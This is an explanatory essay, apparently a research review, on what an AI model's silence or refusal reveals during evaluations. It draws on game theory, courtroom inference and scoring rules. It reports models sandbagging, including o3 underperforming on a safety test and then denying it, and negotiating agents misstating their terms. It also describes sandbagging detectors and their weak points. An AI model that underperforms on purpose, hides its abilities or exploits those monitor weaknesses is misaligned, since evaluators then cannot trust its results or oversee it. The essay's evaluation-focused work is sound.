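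Much of the model's restraint came from doubt about the note. It sandbagged about 95% of the time when its written reasoning accepted the note, but only about 6% of the time when it suspected the note was untrue. The researchers then trained the model on invented documents that made the note more believable, and the overall sandbagging rate rose to 96%. The model still never sandbagged without the note.

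This is very close to the calculating respondent in the unraveling argument, but the researchers had supplied the hidden goal. They had first looked for models that would fake good behavior without being given a hidden goal, by placing 13 open-weight models in scenarios where misbehaving would avert a threat such as being decommissioned. None reliably faked good behavior. Most either declined to misbehave on grounds of honesty or misbehaved despite knowing that it was a test.

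Sandbagging also occurs outside model organisms. Cywiński and colleagues mention an earlier report that OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it.

### Concealment in games and negotiations

A respondent that calculates also has to judge how much each answer gives away. The party game The Chameleon tests this skill. Every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word from a list. Each player says one word, and they all vote on who the chameleon is. If they catch the chameleon, it can still win by guessing the secret word. The other players therefore need to choose words that let them recognize one another without revealing the secret word.

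Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had language models play this game. In four-player games with 16 possible words, GPT-5 players identified a GPT-5 chameleon 64% of the time but never won, because the chameleon always worked out the word. They could have won 23% of games by ignoring the secret word and always voting for whoever spoke first. That vote is right a quarter of the time, and a chameleon with no clues guesses wrong 15 times out of 16. Instructions to conceal more often had little effect.

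Sakhawat, Sadab and Shahriar (2026), in *AIDG*, seem to have found the opposite. In their games, one model held a secret and another tried to discover it through conversation. The holders won 86.6% of 439 games with six models. In the free-form version, questioners won 21.9% of games when they began with a hypothesis to confirm, but only 3.5% when they began without one. In a version like Twenty Questions, 41.3% of all games ended because the questioner broke a rule against guessing directly, so the holders won partly because of their opponents' mistakes.

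The two studies are compatible if models are good at declining to answer and bad at judging what a partial answer reveals. A holder in a free-form conversation can win by refusing every question, but a player in The Chameleon has to say something. Sakhawat and colleagues suggest that refusal training may explain part of the holders' success. All six models, including one with only 8 billion parameters, were about equally good at holding secrets, but they varied widely as questioners. If keeping the secret took much calculation, the larger models would probably have been better at it.

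Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may play better. Some results from 2026 show more deliberate concealment. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares the private reasoning of AI buyers in a simulated supply chain with what they told the other side, and reports that some buyers described terms as barely acceptable when their reasoning showed they expected a large profit. But the amount buyers disclosed depended little on what they had to hide. "Low-type" buyers truthfully disclosed their private information at an average rate of 52.1%, and "high-type" buyers at 48.2%, so a supplier would learn very little about a buyer's type from its silence.

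A respondent may also have to judge what will happen to the information it discloses. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, studied ten models in a negotiation between an inventor and an investor. In a secure setting, the system would delete everything the inventor had disclosed if the two sides reached no deal, which made full disclosure the rational strategy. But a model cannot inspect the setting, so it has to judge from the text it receives whether the setting is secure. A model that misjudges this could withhold information when disclosing it would have served its goal.

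Current models therefore most resemble the calculating respondent when a prompt gives them a goal and explains how the questioner will use the answer. They can then adjust what they hide, though often crudely. Without such a prompt, a refusal on a sensitive subject is more likely to result from training. To interpret it skeptically, a questioner needs some evidence that it was strategic, such as a refusal rate that changes with the stated consequences, as Kimi's rate of sandbagging did.

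### Has anyone tested unraveling on language models?

No study appears to have tested unraveling with language models under the conditions the argument assumes. The closest is *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), which introduces MixTalk, a game for pairs of models. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and chooses which to state. The receiver can check some of the sender's claims at a cost, then must estimate all the facts, including those the sender left out.

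To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers compared rules using one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver couldn't check anything, the sender lied and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of every fact the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped lying and left out unfavorable facts instead. Grossman and Milgrom would expect a seller to begin the same way.

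The unraveling continues only if the receiver assumes the worst about whatever is missing, and the receivers showed little sign of doing this. The researchers measured how far each receiver's estimates of omitted facts fell below the average, so a receiver that drew no conclusion from silence would score 0. In the main tournament, the five models scored between 0.03 and 0.10 in the smaller games. In the larger games, senders left out at least half of the facts, weighted by importance, yet three receivers scored between −0.02 and 0. Jin and colleagues found that people make a similar mistake in disclosure experiments.

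GPT-5 mini was also more pessimistic about omitted facts when it couldn't check claims than when it could, even though in theory silence should look worst when evidence is easy to show.

Silence may still have made senders less successful. Gemini 3 Flash left out the most and was one of the least successful senders, and Mahmud and colleagues say its passivity made receivers more suspicious. But it also gave by far the least convincing justifications for its claims, which could explain much of its poor performance.

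The receivers had some reason to read silence mildly. Every claim reduced the sender's payoff, and for some facts senders benefited when the receiver's estimate was accurate rather than high, so an omission did not always hide bad news. A direct test would let senders disclose evidence without reducing their payoff and give them a single motive that the receiver knows. The receiver would also know that the sender has the evidence, and the two would play repeatedly, to see whether only senders with the worst evidence eventually stay silent. The researchers would need to choose subjects that the models' developers had not trained them to refuse, since a receiver's skepticism would not change those refusals.

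## Penalties for silence and the questioner's commitment

A questioner who can't tell what a non-answer means still has to decide how to respond. They can treat a silent model as if it has a dangerous ability without believing that it does. An evaluator may think a model probably can't help anyone build a weapon and still want strong safeguards on it, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

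### When a small probability is enough

Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, after the evaluator has taken the test results into account. Let F be the cost of a false alarm (safeguards on a harmless model) and M the cost of a miss (no safeguards on a dangerous one). Adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving them out has an expected cost of pM. The evaluator should therefore act as if the model is capable when

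p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

It is hard to get the probability below a threshold that low. In an earlier example, an evaluator began with a 50% probability that the model had the ability, and one failed test lowered it to about 9%, even with sandbagging ruled out. That is a good reason to think the model lacks the ability, but not to release it without safeguards. A second, independent failure would lower the probability to about 1%. But if half of all capable models always hold back, no number of failures can lower it below a third.

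An evaluator who applies this rule can have an accurate estimate of how many silent models are dangerous, yet restrict all of them as a precaution. The false alarm still burdens the weak models and their users, but the evaluator has a reason for imposing that burden.

The rule also affects the incentive to sandbag. If a model will get the same safeguards whether it passes or fails, it gains nothing by failing on purpose, but the incentive returns if enough failures can get the safeguards removed.

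### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections before it had established that the model needed them. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people who have basic technical training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests related to these weapons. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 could give this level of help.

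According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the stronger standard applies if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Uncertainty therefore counts in favor of safeguards. Sonnet 3.7 did not need the stronger safeguards because it was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic also ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, so it was not assuming the worst in every case.

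A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, was confused about how a model that had "reached ASL-3" differed from one that the company treated as if it had. The difference is between a belief about the model and a decision about its safeguards. Anthropic had decided on the safeguards while its evaluators were still determining whether the model had reached ASL-3.

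Anthropic did not publish values for F and M, but several of its choices kept F low. The new filters blocked only a narrow range of content, at first just content about biological weapons, and vetted users could get exemptions. Anthropic expected some false positives and a moderate increase in computing costs. It also said it might remove the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary. Even a false alarm would have some value, because the company wanted to practice using the safeguards before it had to rely on them.

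The Opus 4 case is a precedent for acting before a question is settled. It is not a precedent for treating a refusal as a confession, because the doubt about the model came from its strong results rather than from silence. Anthropic also wrote the rule, judged whether the model met it, and paid for the safeguards. The forum post criticizes the company for changing an earlier commitment, and any questioner that can rewrite its own rules could do the same.

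### Why threats lose their force

Safeguards protect people from what a silent model may be able to do. A questioner may also want to penalize silence heavily enough that the model discloses what it knows. This requires commitment, the ability to bind yourself in advance to a penalty you may later prefer not to carry out.

Baliga and Ely (2016), in *Torture and the Commitment Problem*, analyze an extreme case in which an interrogator holds a prisoner who may or may not know about a planned attack. The interrogator demands information that can be checked and tortures the prisoner for not providing any. Baliga and Ely ask only how much true information the threat could produce, and set aside torture meant to terrorize people or extract false confessions. They assume the interrogator would rather avoid torture, for moral, legal or practical reasons.

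An interrogator with perfect commitment could threaten just enough torture to make an informed prisoner talk. The threat would be worthwhile, in this narrow sense, if

μΔ > (1 − μ)c

where μ is the probability that the prisoner is informed, Δ is the harm a day of torture does to the prisoner, and c is its cost to the interrogator. But if every informed prisoner talks, only the uninformed stay silent. The interrogator would have to go on torturing someone whose silence had just proved that there was nothing to reveal.

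Without that commitment, the interrogator reconsiders after each round. Each silence lowers the probability that the prisoner is informed, just as a failed test lowers the probability that a model is capable. If that probability starts at 1/2 and an informed prisoner has a half chance of disclosing something in each round, it falls to 1/3 after one silence, 1/5 after two, and 1/9 after three. If the interrogator gains 1 from a disclosure and loses 0.15 by carrying out the threat, the expected gain is about 0.14 in the first round, 0.04 in the second, and −0.04 in the third, so the interrogator should stop after two rounds. An informed prisoner who foresees this has a reason to stay silent.

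Baliga and Ely prove that the number of rounds of torture has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how much the prisoner knows. If each round is as bad for the interrogator as for the prisoner, their formula gives a limit of two rounds when the initial probability is 1/2, and 29 when it is 3/4. The limit is the same however short the rounds are. An interrogator who can reconsider every hour instead of every day therefore has a threat only 1/24 as large, and as the rounds get shorter, the value of the threat approaches zero.

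Talking creates a different problem, because a prisoner who reveals one fact proves that they are informed and suggests that they know more. This gives the interrogator a strong reason to demand the rest. Baliga and Ely compare this to the "ratchet effect" in regulation, where a firm that shows it is efficient then faces stricter targets. In the worst equilibrium for the interrogator, prisoners refuse every demand because they expect any disclosure to lead to further demands, so the threat gains the interrogator nothing. Having harsher methods available can make this worse, because a prisoner who gives in to a mild threat may then face a severe one.

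Hiring someone who enjoys inflicting punishment would make the threat against silent prisoners more credible. But that person would not want to stop when a prisoner cooperated, and the employer could still step in once it was clear that the prisoner knew nothing.

Small payments work much better than threats. In an extension of the model, the interrogator pays for information and can commit to only one payment at a time. Baliga and Ely find that this works even when the payments are tiny and almost continuous. An interrogator who pays gets information in return, while one who carries out a threat is left worse off and has received no information. Payments also don't harm an uninformed prisoner, who can't earn them.

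### What carries over to AI models

Some penalties on AI models are much easier to commit to than the interrogator's threat. A grading program can deduct a point from every model that declines to answer, at almost no expense, and will still do so after a thousand refusals. Withholding a release is harder to commit to, because the company loses revenue while it waits and each failed attempt to find a dangerous ability makes it easier to argue that there is none.

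The sequence 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 also assumes that an informed respondent has a new chance of disclosing in every round. Models may be more consistent. If half the models that know a secret reveal it at the first request and the other half never do, the probability that a silent model knows the secret falls to 1/3 after the first round and stays there. Further silence provides no more evidence, though the evaluator may grow more confident.

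The ratchet effect applies more directly, because a model that demonstrates one hacking skill gives its evaluators a reason to look for others and add restrictions. The evaluators could promise to ignore what they find, but a developer that discovered a serious danger would have good reason to break that promise, and outsiders would probably want it to.

Payments have a clear counterpart in training, where a developer could reward a model for each verifiable artifact it produces. The developer would willingly give the reward because it would have the artifact, and a model without the ability would receive no reward. But the reward would have to outweigh whatever the model expected to lose by revealing the ability. It's also unclear what a developer could offer a model after training that would reliably affect its behavior.

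### How penalties produce guesses

Even a penalty that the questioner can commit to has a side effect on models that don't know the answer. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and silence costs S points. A model that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p)L from answering and −S from staying silent. If it wants the highest score, it should answer when

p > (L − S) / (1 + L)

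With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, a higher cost for silence quickly makes guessing worthwhile:

| Cost of silence (S) | Answering pays above a confidence of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 0% |

When the questioner penalizes silence as heavily as a wrong answer, a model does at least as well by guessing as by admitting ignorance, however unlikely the guess is to be right. The questioner then gets an answer from every model, but the answers are often wrong.

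The penalty for silence also puts less pressure than its size suggests on a model that is hiding something. Such a model can stay silent or give a false answer, and it will choose whichever has the smaller penalty. Revealing the truth therefore gains it 1 point plus the smaller of L and S, so raising S above L adds no pressure. With L and S both at 3, a model with a strong enough motive to hide the answer will still hide it, perhaps with a false answer that resembles an honest guess.

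The questioner could raise both penalties. If the penalty is 3 points for silence and 15 for a wrong answer, a model does better by guessing only when it is more than 75% confident, the same threshold as with penalties of 0 and 3. But a model that honestly admits ignorance still loses 3 points each time. The questioner also has to recognize wrong answers to penalize them, which is difficult when the model may know something the questioner doesn't.

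### Why models guess

Many tests of AI models give no credit for "I don't know" and deduct nothing for mistakes. In the formula, L and S are then both zero, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this helps explain why models make confident false statements. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit.

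"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but developers want high test scores, and guessing raises them.

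OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

A penalty for silence can cancel out the benefit of a penalty for mistakes. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it made almost three times as many mistakes. If each mistake lost a point, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score much higher, with −4 points per 100 questions to o4-mini's −51. But if declining also lost a point, GPT-5-thinking-mini would fall to −56, below o4-mini's −52.

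Kalai and colleagues propose telling models the penalty in advance, along with the confidence above which they should answer. If declining costs nothing, a threshold t corresponds to a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. That is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of this work, tested a simple way to reduce errors. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, which would discourage a developer from using it. The researchers then told the models that declining would earn half a point, which gives the same incentive as a penalty of 1 for mistakes. With that penalty,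 the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

### Do models respond to stated penalties?

The formula assumes that a model has an accurate estimate of its chance of being right and acts on it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but not an accurate estimate. Experiments suggest that models also often fail to act on the estimates they have.

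The four frontier models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at the thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found even less response to penalties on medical questions. Each of 11 models faced 1,273 questions under five penalty conditions, and none declined any. On harder science questions, some models declined more often when the penalty was higher. GPT-4o declined about 5% at baseline and 21% when the penalty for a mistake was 100 points.

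Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and asked models how confident they were. The models almost never declined to answer, even when their stated confidence implied they should. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made little difference. When the researchers discarded answers when the stated confidence was too low to justify them, GPT-5-mini's average score on a very difficult test rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where never answering scores 0.

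The wording of the instructions can matter far more than the size of the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

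Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their decisions still barely followed the rule. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Evaluators still have reason for caution, because a change in the prompt could make a model stay silent much more often without changing its knowledge or incentives.

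An evaluator can use a threshold on the model's confidence to decide whether it should answer, as Wang and colleagues did, instead of leaving that decision to the model. In Moon's experiments, this worked well at a threshold of 50% when the evaluator had calibrated the confidence scores on similar questions. When the scores were calibrated on a different set of questions, it sometimes did worse than never answering. The method also depends on the model signaling its confidence honestly, so it is little help against a model that is hiding what it knows.

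Rewards for admitting ignorance may work better than penalties for mistakes. One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected score when the model is more than 70% confident. According to Moon, models in the I-CALM experiments were much more sensitive to the reward than to the error penalty, though whether there was a reward seemed to matter more than its size. Under the same prompt, a model that says "I don't know" is also asked for its best guess, which gives the questioner something to check without penalizing the admission.

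All of this is consistent with the argument that grading encourages guessing. Training can make a model guess out of habit, without calculating whether a guess is worthwhile. A penalty stated in the prompt can affect guessing only through how the model responds to the prompt, and that response may depend more on habit than on the stated penalty.

### What courts infer from silence

In law, an "adverse inference" is a conclusion drawn against someone who stays silent or fails to produce evidence. American civil courts may draw one when a party controlled a document and did not produce it. This resembles Grossman's argument, since the court knows that the party had the evidence. In American criminal trials, the Fifth Amendment bars the jury from holding a defendant's silence against them.

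English law takes a middle course. Since 1994, a jury has been able to draw an inference when a defendant relies in court on a fact that they could reasonably have mentioned to the police but did not. The jury may weigh that silence as evidence but cannot convict on it alone, and the judge must explain the limits of the inference. These conditions allow for innocent reasons for staying silent.

People seem inclined to infer guilt from silence whether or not the law allows it. PsyPost's *New research uncovers Miranda penalty* describes two experiments in which participants read about criminal cases and rated how likely the suspects were to be guilty. They gave higher ratings to suspects who stayed silent, even when those suspects had explicitly invoked their right to do so.

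The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought a right to silence helped only the guilty, because the innocent would want to speak. Seidmann and Stein, in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, argue that it also helps the innocent, because it gives the guilty an alternative to lying. If silence counts against suspects, guilty ones will invent stories. Juries know this and become less willing to believe any uncorroborated story, even a true one. If silence is safe, some guilty suspects will choose it, and the remaining stories become more believable.

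Suppose 90 of 100 suspects are guilty, and a jury convicts anyone who is at least 85% likely to be guilty. No suspect has evidence to support their story. If all 90 guilty suspects invent stories, each story is 90% likely to come from a guilty person, so the jury convicts everyone, including the 10 innocent suspects. If 80 of the guilty stay silent instead, half of the remaining 20 stories are true, so the jury acquits the 10 innocent suspects and the 10 liars.

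*The Effects of a Right to Silence* (Seidmann, 2005) models the argument as a game in which suspects don't know what witnesses have told the police. A false story is therefore risky, so a guilty suspect has a reason to prefer silence. Seidmann finds that a right to silence can reduce convictions of innocent people who tell the truth. It may also lower the overall conviction rate without changing how many suspects confess.

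The right can also protect innocent suspects who stay silent. A true account may conflict with a mistaken witness's testimony and look like a lie, so an innocent person may be safer saying nothing. If some innocent people stay silent for this reason, silence is weaker evidence of guilt. Overconfident AI models face a similar risk, since their honest failures can look like sandbagging.

How much the innocent gain depends on how many guilty suspects choose silence. Critics point out that many confess or lie despite the right to silence, so juries still have reason to doubt an innocent person's story. Mialon (2005), in *An Economic Theory of the Fifth Amendment*, uses a different model and finds that the right can improve welfare only if juries are unduly biased against defendants. The Miranda experiments show that people are suspicious of silence, but they don't show that people are more suspicious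 than the evidence warrants.

An AI evaluator could offer the equivalent of a right to silence by letting models decline a test without penalty. Some models that would otherwise fail on purpose might decline instead, and the remaining failures would then be better evidence of inability. As with Seidmann's suspects, this would work only if models that faked a failure risked being caught, and if declining led to better treatment than getting caught.

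An evaluator worried about weapons can't let a model escape safeguards by declining the test. If the probability that the model is dangerous remains above 2%, and missing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it should get the safeguards anyway. The evaluator could still promise not to impose anything harsher, such as retraining, on a model just for declining, but that promise would be hardest to keep when the refusal looked most suspicious.

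## Question protocols that make non-answers informative

Penalties and promises change what a model gains by withholding an answer. An evaluator can also change the questions to help distinguish a model that is withholding an answer from one that doesn't have it. Some responses are much more likely from a model that is withholding, such as a score too far below chance to be luck, wrong answers that keep changing, failures on easy questions, or an account that conflicts with evidence the model didn't know about.

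### Scores too low to be luck

Suppose a man says a head injury has destroyed his memory. A psychologist shows him 100 pictures, then pairs each one with a new picture and asks which of the two he has seen before. If he remembers nothing, he will get about 50 right by guessing. If he is faking and avoids the pictures he recognizes, he may get only 35 right. The probability of scoring 35 or less by guessing is about 0.002, so the low score suggests he remembers the pictures.

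Psychologists call this a symptom validity test. An evaluator can test an AI model the same way by asking two-option questions and requiring an answer to each, which rules out "I don't know".

The 0.002 means that about one in 500 ignorant models would score 35 or less, not that a model with such a score has a 0.002 probability of being ignorant. A model that knows every answer but deliberately gets each one wrong with 65% probability is about 97 times as likely as a guesser to score exactly 35. If the evaluator initially thinks that one model in 100 does this and the rest guess, a score of 35 raises the probability of withholding from 1% to about 50%. A second score of 35 on new questions raises it to about 99%.

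A score near 50 is much weaker evidence of ignorance, because a model that knows the answers can get half of them right on purpose. To be convincing, its scores would also have to vary as much as a guesser's. A guesser gets exactly 50 right only about 8% of the time, so three such scores in a row would be suspicious too.

An ignorant model can also score below chance if the questions mislead it. People who have never studied physics may do worse than chance on questions about falling objects, because intuition favors the wrong answers. The evaluator can check for this by first giving the questions to weaker models that almost certainly lack the knowledge. A model that always picks the first option will also score below chance if the right answer is rarely first, so the evaluator should shuffle the options.

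Tests with two options leave the most room for scores below chance. With ten options, a guesser gets about 10 questions out of 100 right, and the score would have to fall to 2 to be as surprising as a 35 on a two-option test.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried this method on three small language models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini), following a plan published in advance. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, under four types of instruction, for 24,000 answers in all. When the instruction was to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

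When Cacioli told the models to do badly, Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama followed it, but apparently without working out which answers to avoid. It chose option E or F 58% of the time, and on physics questions whose right answer was E, its score rose by 33 percentage points.

Cacioli also asked the models to pick the option least likely to be correct. Qwen and Phi scored below 10% in seven of eight model-subject combinations, and Qwen got only 2.4% right in economics. They evidently knew enough to avoid many right answers, but did not do so when asked only to underperform.

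In the first experiment, Llama's preference for E and F might have come from the order of the options. Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), therefore rotated the options so that each answer appeared under a different letter. Llama still chose E about half the time. Its answers to individual questions often changed, and the main planned test gave an ambiguous result, but the distribution of letters barely changed.

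Llama got 72.1% of the questions right when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly. An evaluator who looked only at the questions with the answer at A would see a score well below chance and might conclude that Llama was avoiding answers it knew, when it was mostly avoiding A. But the 72.1% suggests that Llama's answers still partly reflected what it knew, because if it had chosen E without regard to the question, it would have gotten only about half of those questions right.

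Such clustering could be a warning sign, and an evaluator can look for it without access to the model's internals. However, Cacioli doesn't know how often it would raise false alarms, and a model that doesn't know the answers may also favor one letter. Cacioli's third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), tested two Llama models and found that both always chose the letter I when the prompt asked for a letter but contained no question. A more capable model may not leave such a pattern. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026) reports that this kind of shortcut can be canceled out, and recommends a check against the answer key that doesn't depend on any removable pattern.

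The third study also told the two models to identify the right answer and then choose a different one, which is almost exactly the behavior a forced-choice test is meant to catch. They chose option I 99.9% and 87.4% of the time. Llama-3-8B got 9.9% right, which is what an evaluator would expect from a model with no knowledge of the material.

All these models are small and a few generations old. A frontier model would probably find it easier to identify the right answer and avoid it, producing the below-chance scores that the test detects. But it could probably also score at chance on purpose, since van der Weij and colleagues found that models could target a particular score. Forced choice may therefore work best on models that can identify the right answers but don't account for how a guesser would score. Cacioli notes that scores below chance are rare even among people who fake memory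 loss, and clinicians usually combine several tests.

### The same question in different forms

An evaluator can also ask a question several times in different words. Suppose the question is about an alloy's melting point, which is 1,100°C. A model with a mistaken belief might say 900°C every time. A model hiding the right answer has to make up a wrong one. If each version comes in a separate conversation, the model can't see its earlier answers, so it may say 900°C, then 1,400°C, then that it isn't sure.

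*Same Question, Different Lies* turns this idea into a detection method called Cross-Context Consistency (C3). It compares the situation to an office where one employee struggles and another only pretends to. The struggling employee has trouble with the same things each time, but the pretender has to keep deciding where to hold back and may not do so consistently.

C3 takes a model's answers to different wordings of the same question and converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It then averages the distances between the embeddings. A large average suggests sandbagging. *Same Question, Different Lies* reports that C3 still picked up a signal where other methods that use only a model's answers failed, both in models prompted to sandbag and in models trained to do so.

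Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* that C3 catches 67% of sandbagging while wrongly flagging 5% of honest cases. If an evaluator starts with a 10% estimate that a model is sandbagging, a flag raises it to about 60%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 4%. That is useful, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to accuse a model of sandbagging.

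Lin and colleagues also found that some rival detectors, trained on the embeddings of deceptive and honest text, had learned to recognize which model wrote a text instead of whether the text was deceptive. These detectors caught 89% of sandbagging when the evaluation mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the sandbagging and honest answers came from the same model. They could even tell two honest models apart. A detector like this could score well in a published test and still be almost useless to an evaluator who wants to know whether one suspect model is sandbagging.

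Another approach, trusted monitoring, has a second AI model read the answers and rate how suspicious they look. Lin and colleagues found that the ratings largely tracked whether the answers were wrong, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. An ignorant model also gives wrong answers, so such a monitor would tend to rate it as suspicious even when it is honest. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing answers from the same model, accounting for correctness, and checking that a detector finds no difference between two honest models.

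C3's own weak point is its assumption that real ignorance is consistent. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) studied a different method with almost the same name, Cross-Contextual Consistency. They put an irrelevant sentence before a question. For example, before a question about a particular singer's record, they added a remark that artists may release records in any year of their careers. They then compared 30 answers given with such sentences to 30 given without them. On SimpleQA's factual questions, a correct answer was more stable than a wrong one about 82% of the time, averaged over 16 models. On high school statistics, the figure was only 60%.

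So wrong answers are often unstable even when nobody has asked the model to pretend. Both findings can be true because Wu and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones, while C3 has to compare two kinds of wrong answer. Honest mistakes may vary more than correct answers, and invented mistakes may vary more than both. But an evaluator who used the model's stable correct answers as the baseline would find honest ignorance suspicious. It would be better to measure how much the model's answers vary on questions it cannot know the answers to, such as the birthdays of invented people, and worry only if its answers vary much more on the dangerous subject.

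An evaluator who wants to catch invented answers should change a question's wording but not its logic or direction. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tested 18 frontier models on sets of logically related questions and found that they frequently contradicted themselves, for example by accepting "if A, then B" but rejecting "if not B, then not A". Calderon and colleagues found that honest models failed to recall many facts when a question was reversed, but that rephrasing it made no significant difference.

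### Failures on easy questions

A weak student usually passes the easy questions and fails the hard ones. A student who fails simple arithmetic but solves a difficult equation was probably careless, cheated or deliberately underperformed, even if the total score looks ordinary.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, makes this precise. It assigns each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, on the same scale. The probability of success is

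P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a test-taker's ability equals the question's difficulty, b, the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance changes as ability moves above or below that point. The evaluator estimates a and b from the results of many other models, so the suspect model has little influence on them.

Suppose two questions both have a discrimination of 2, with difficulties of −1 and 2. One model gets only the easy question right, and another gets only the hard one right. A model of average ability, θ = 0, has about an 88% chance of passing the easy question and a 2% chance of passing the hard one, so it is about 400 times as likely to pass only the easy question as only the hard one. With these two questions, the ratio is the same at any ability, so passing only the hard one is as strange for a weak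 model as for a strong one.

A person-fit statistic extends this comparison to a whole test. It measures how improbable a model's pattern of results is, given the ability those results suggest. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used one to look for sandbagging on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. The paper counted a refusal as a success, so "ability" meant how strictly a model refused.

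In the sandbagging runs, a prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The models were therefore pretending to be safer than usual, which is different from pretending to be less capable. In some runs the model was extra cautious throughout. In others it was cautious only in the category of harm where it was weakest, or only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers set the threshold so that the person-fit test would flag 10% of ordinary models by mistake:

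| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by the person-fit test |
|---|---|
| Its weakest category only | 90% |
| After a trigger phrase only | 97% |
| Everywhere | 35% |

A model that is cautious everywhere is hard to distinguish from a naturally strict one by its pattern of results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore added a second test, which compared the model's estimated ability on 40 questions with an earlier estimate for the same model. This test caught 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious everywhere. Together, the two tests caught 94–97% of the runs in each of the three groups.

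These rates are high, but each group contained only about 30 runs. The 10% false-alarm rate applies only to the person-fit test, and adding a second test can only raise it. All the sandbagging came from prompts, and the researchers say their experiments don't show whether the tests would catch a model trained to evade them.

The same reasoning should apply to capability tests. A model that fails easy chemistry questions while passing hard ones would stand out, as would one whose chemistry score had fallen since an earlier test. But comparing scores over time only works if the model was trying the first time. A new model has no past results, so an evaluator may have to use an older model's instead, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but a difference between two models can have many innocent causes.

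Past answers can also help if the developer is the one holding back, for example by giving evaluators a weaker model than the one it sells. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared answers to 500 selected questions with stored answers from known models and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Even models with very similar overall results differ on many individual questions. Among 41 pairs that a 40-question ability test couldn't tell apart, the typical pair disagreed on more than 1,000 of about 5,000 questions.

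### Claim first, evidence second

An evaluator often has its own evidence, such as a record of what a model did during a test. If the evaluator shows this evidence immediately, the model can fit its story to it. *Designing Interrogations* (Ispano and Vida, 2023) shows how a questioner can do better by asking questions before revealing the evidence.

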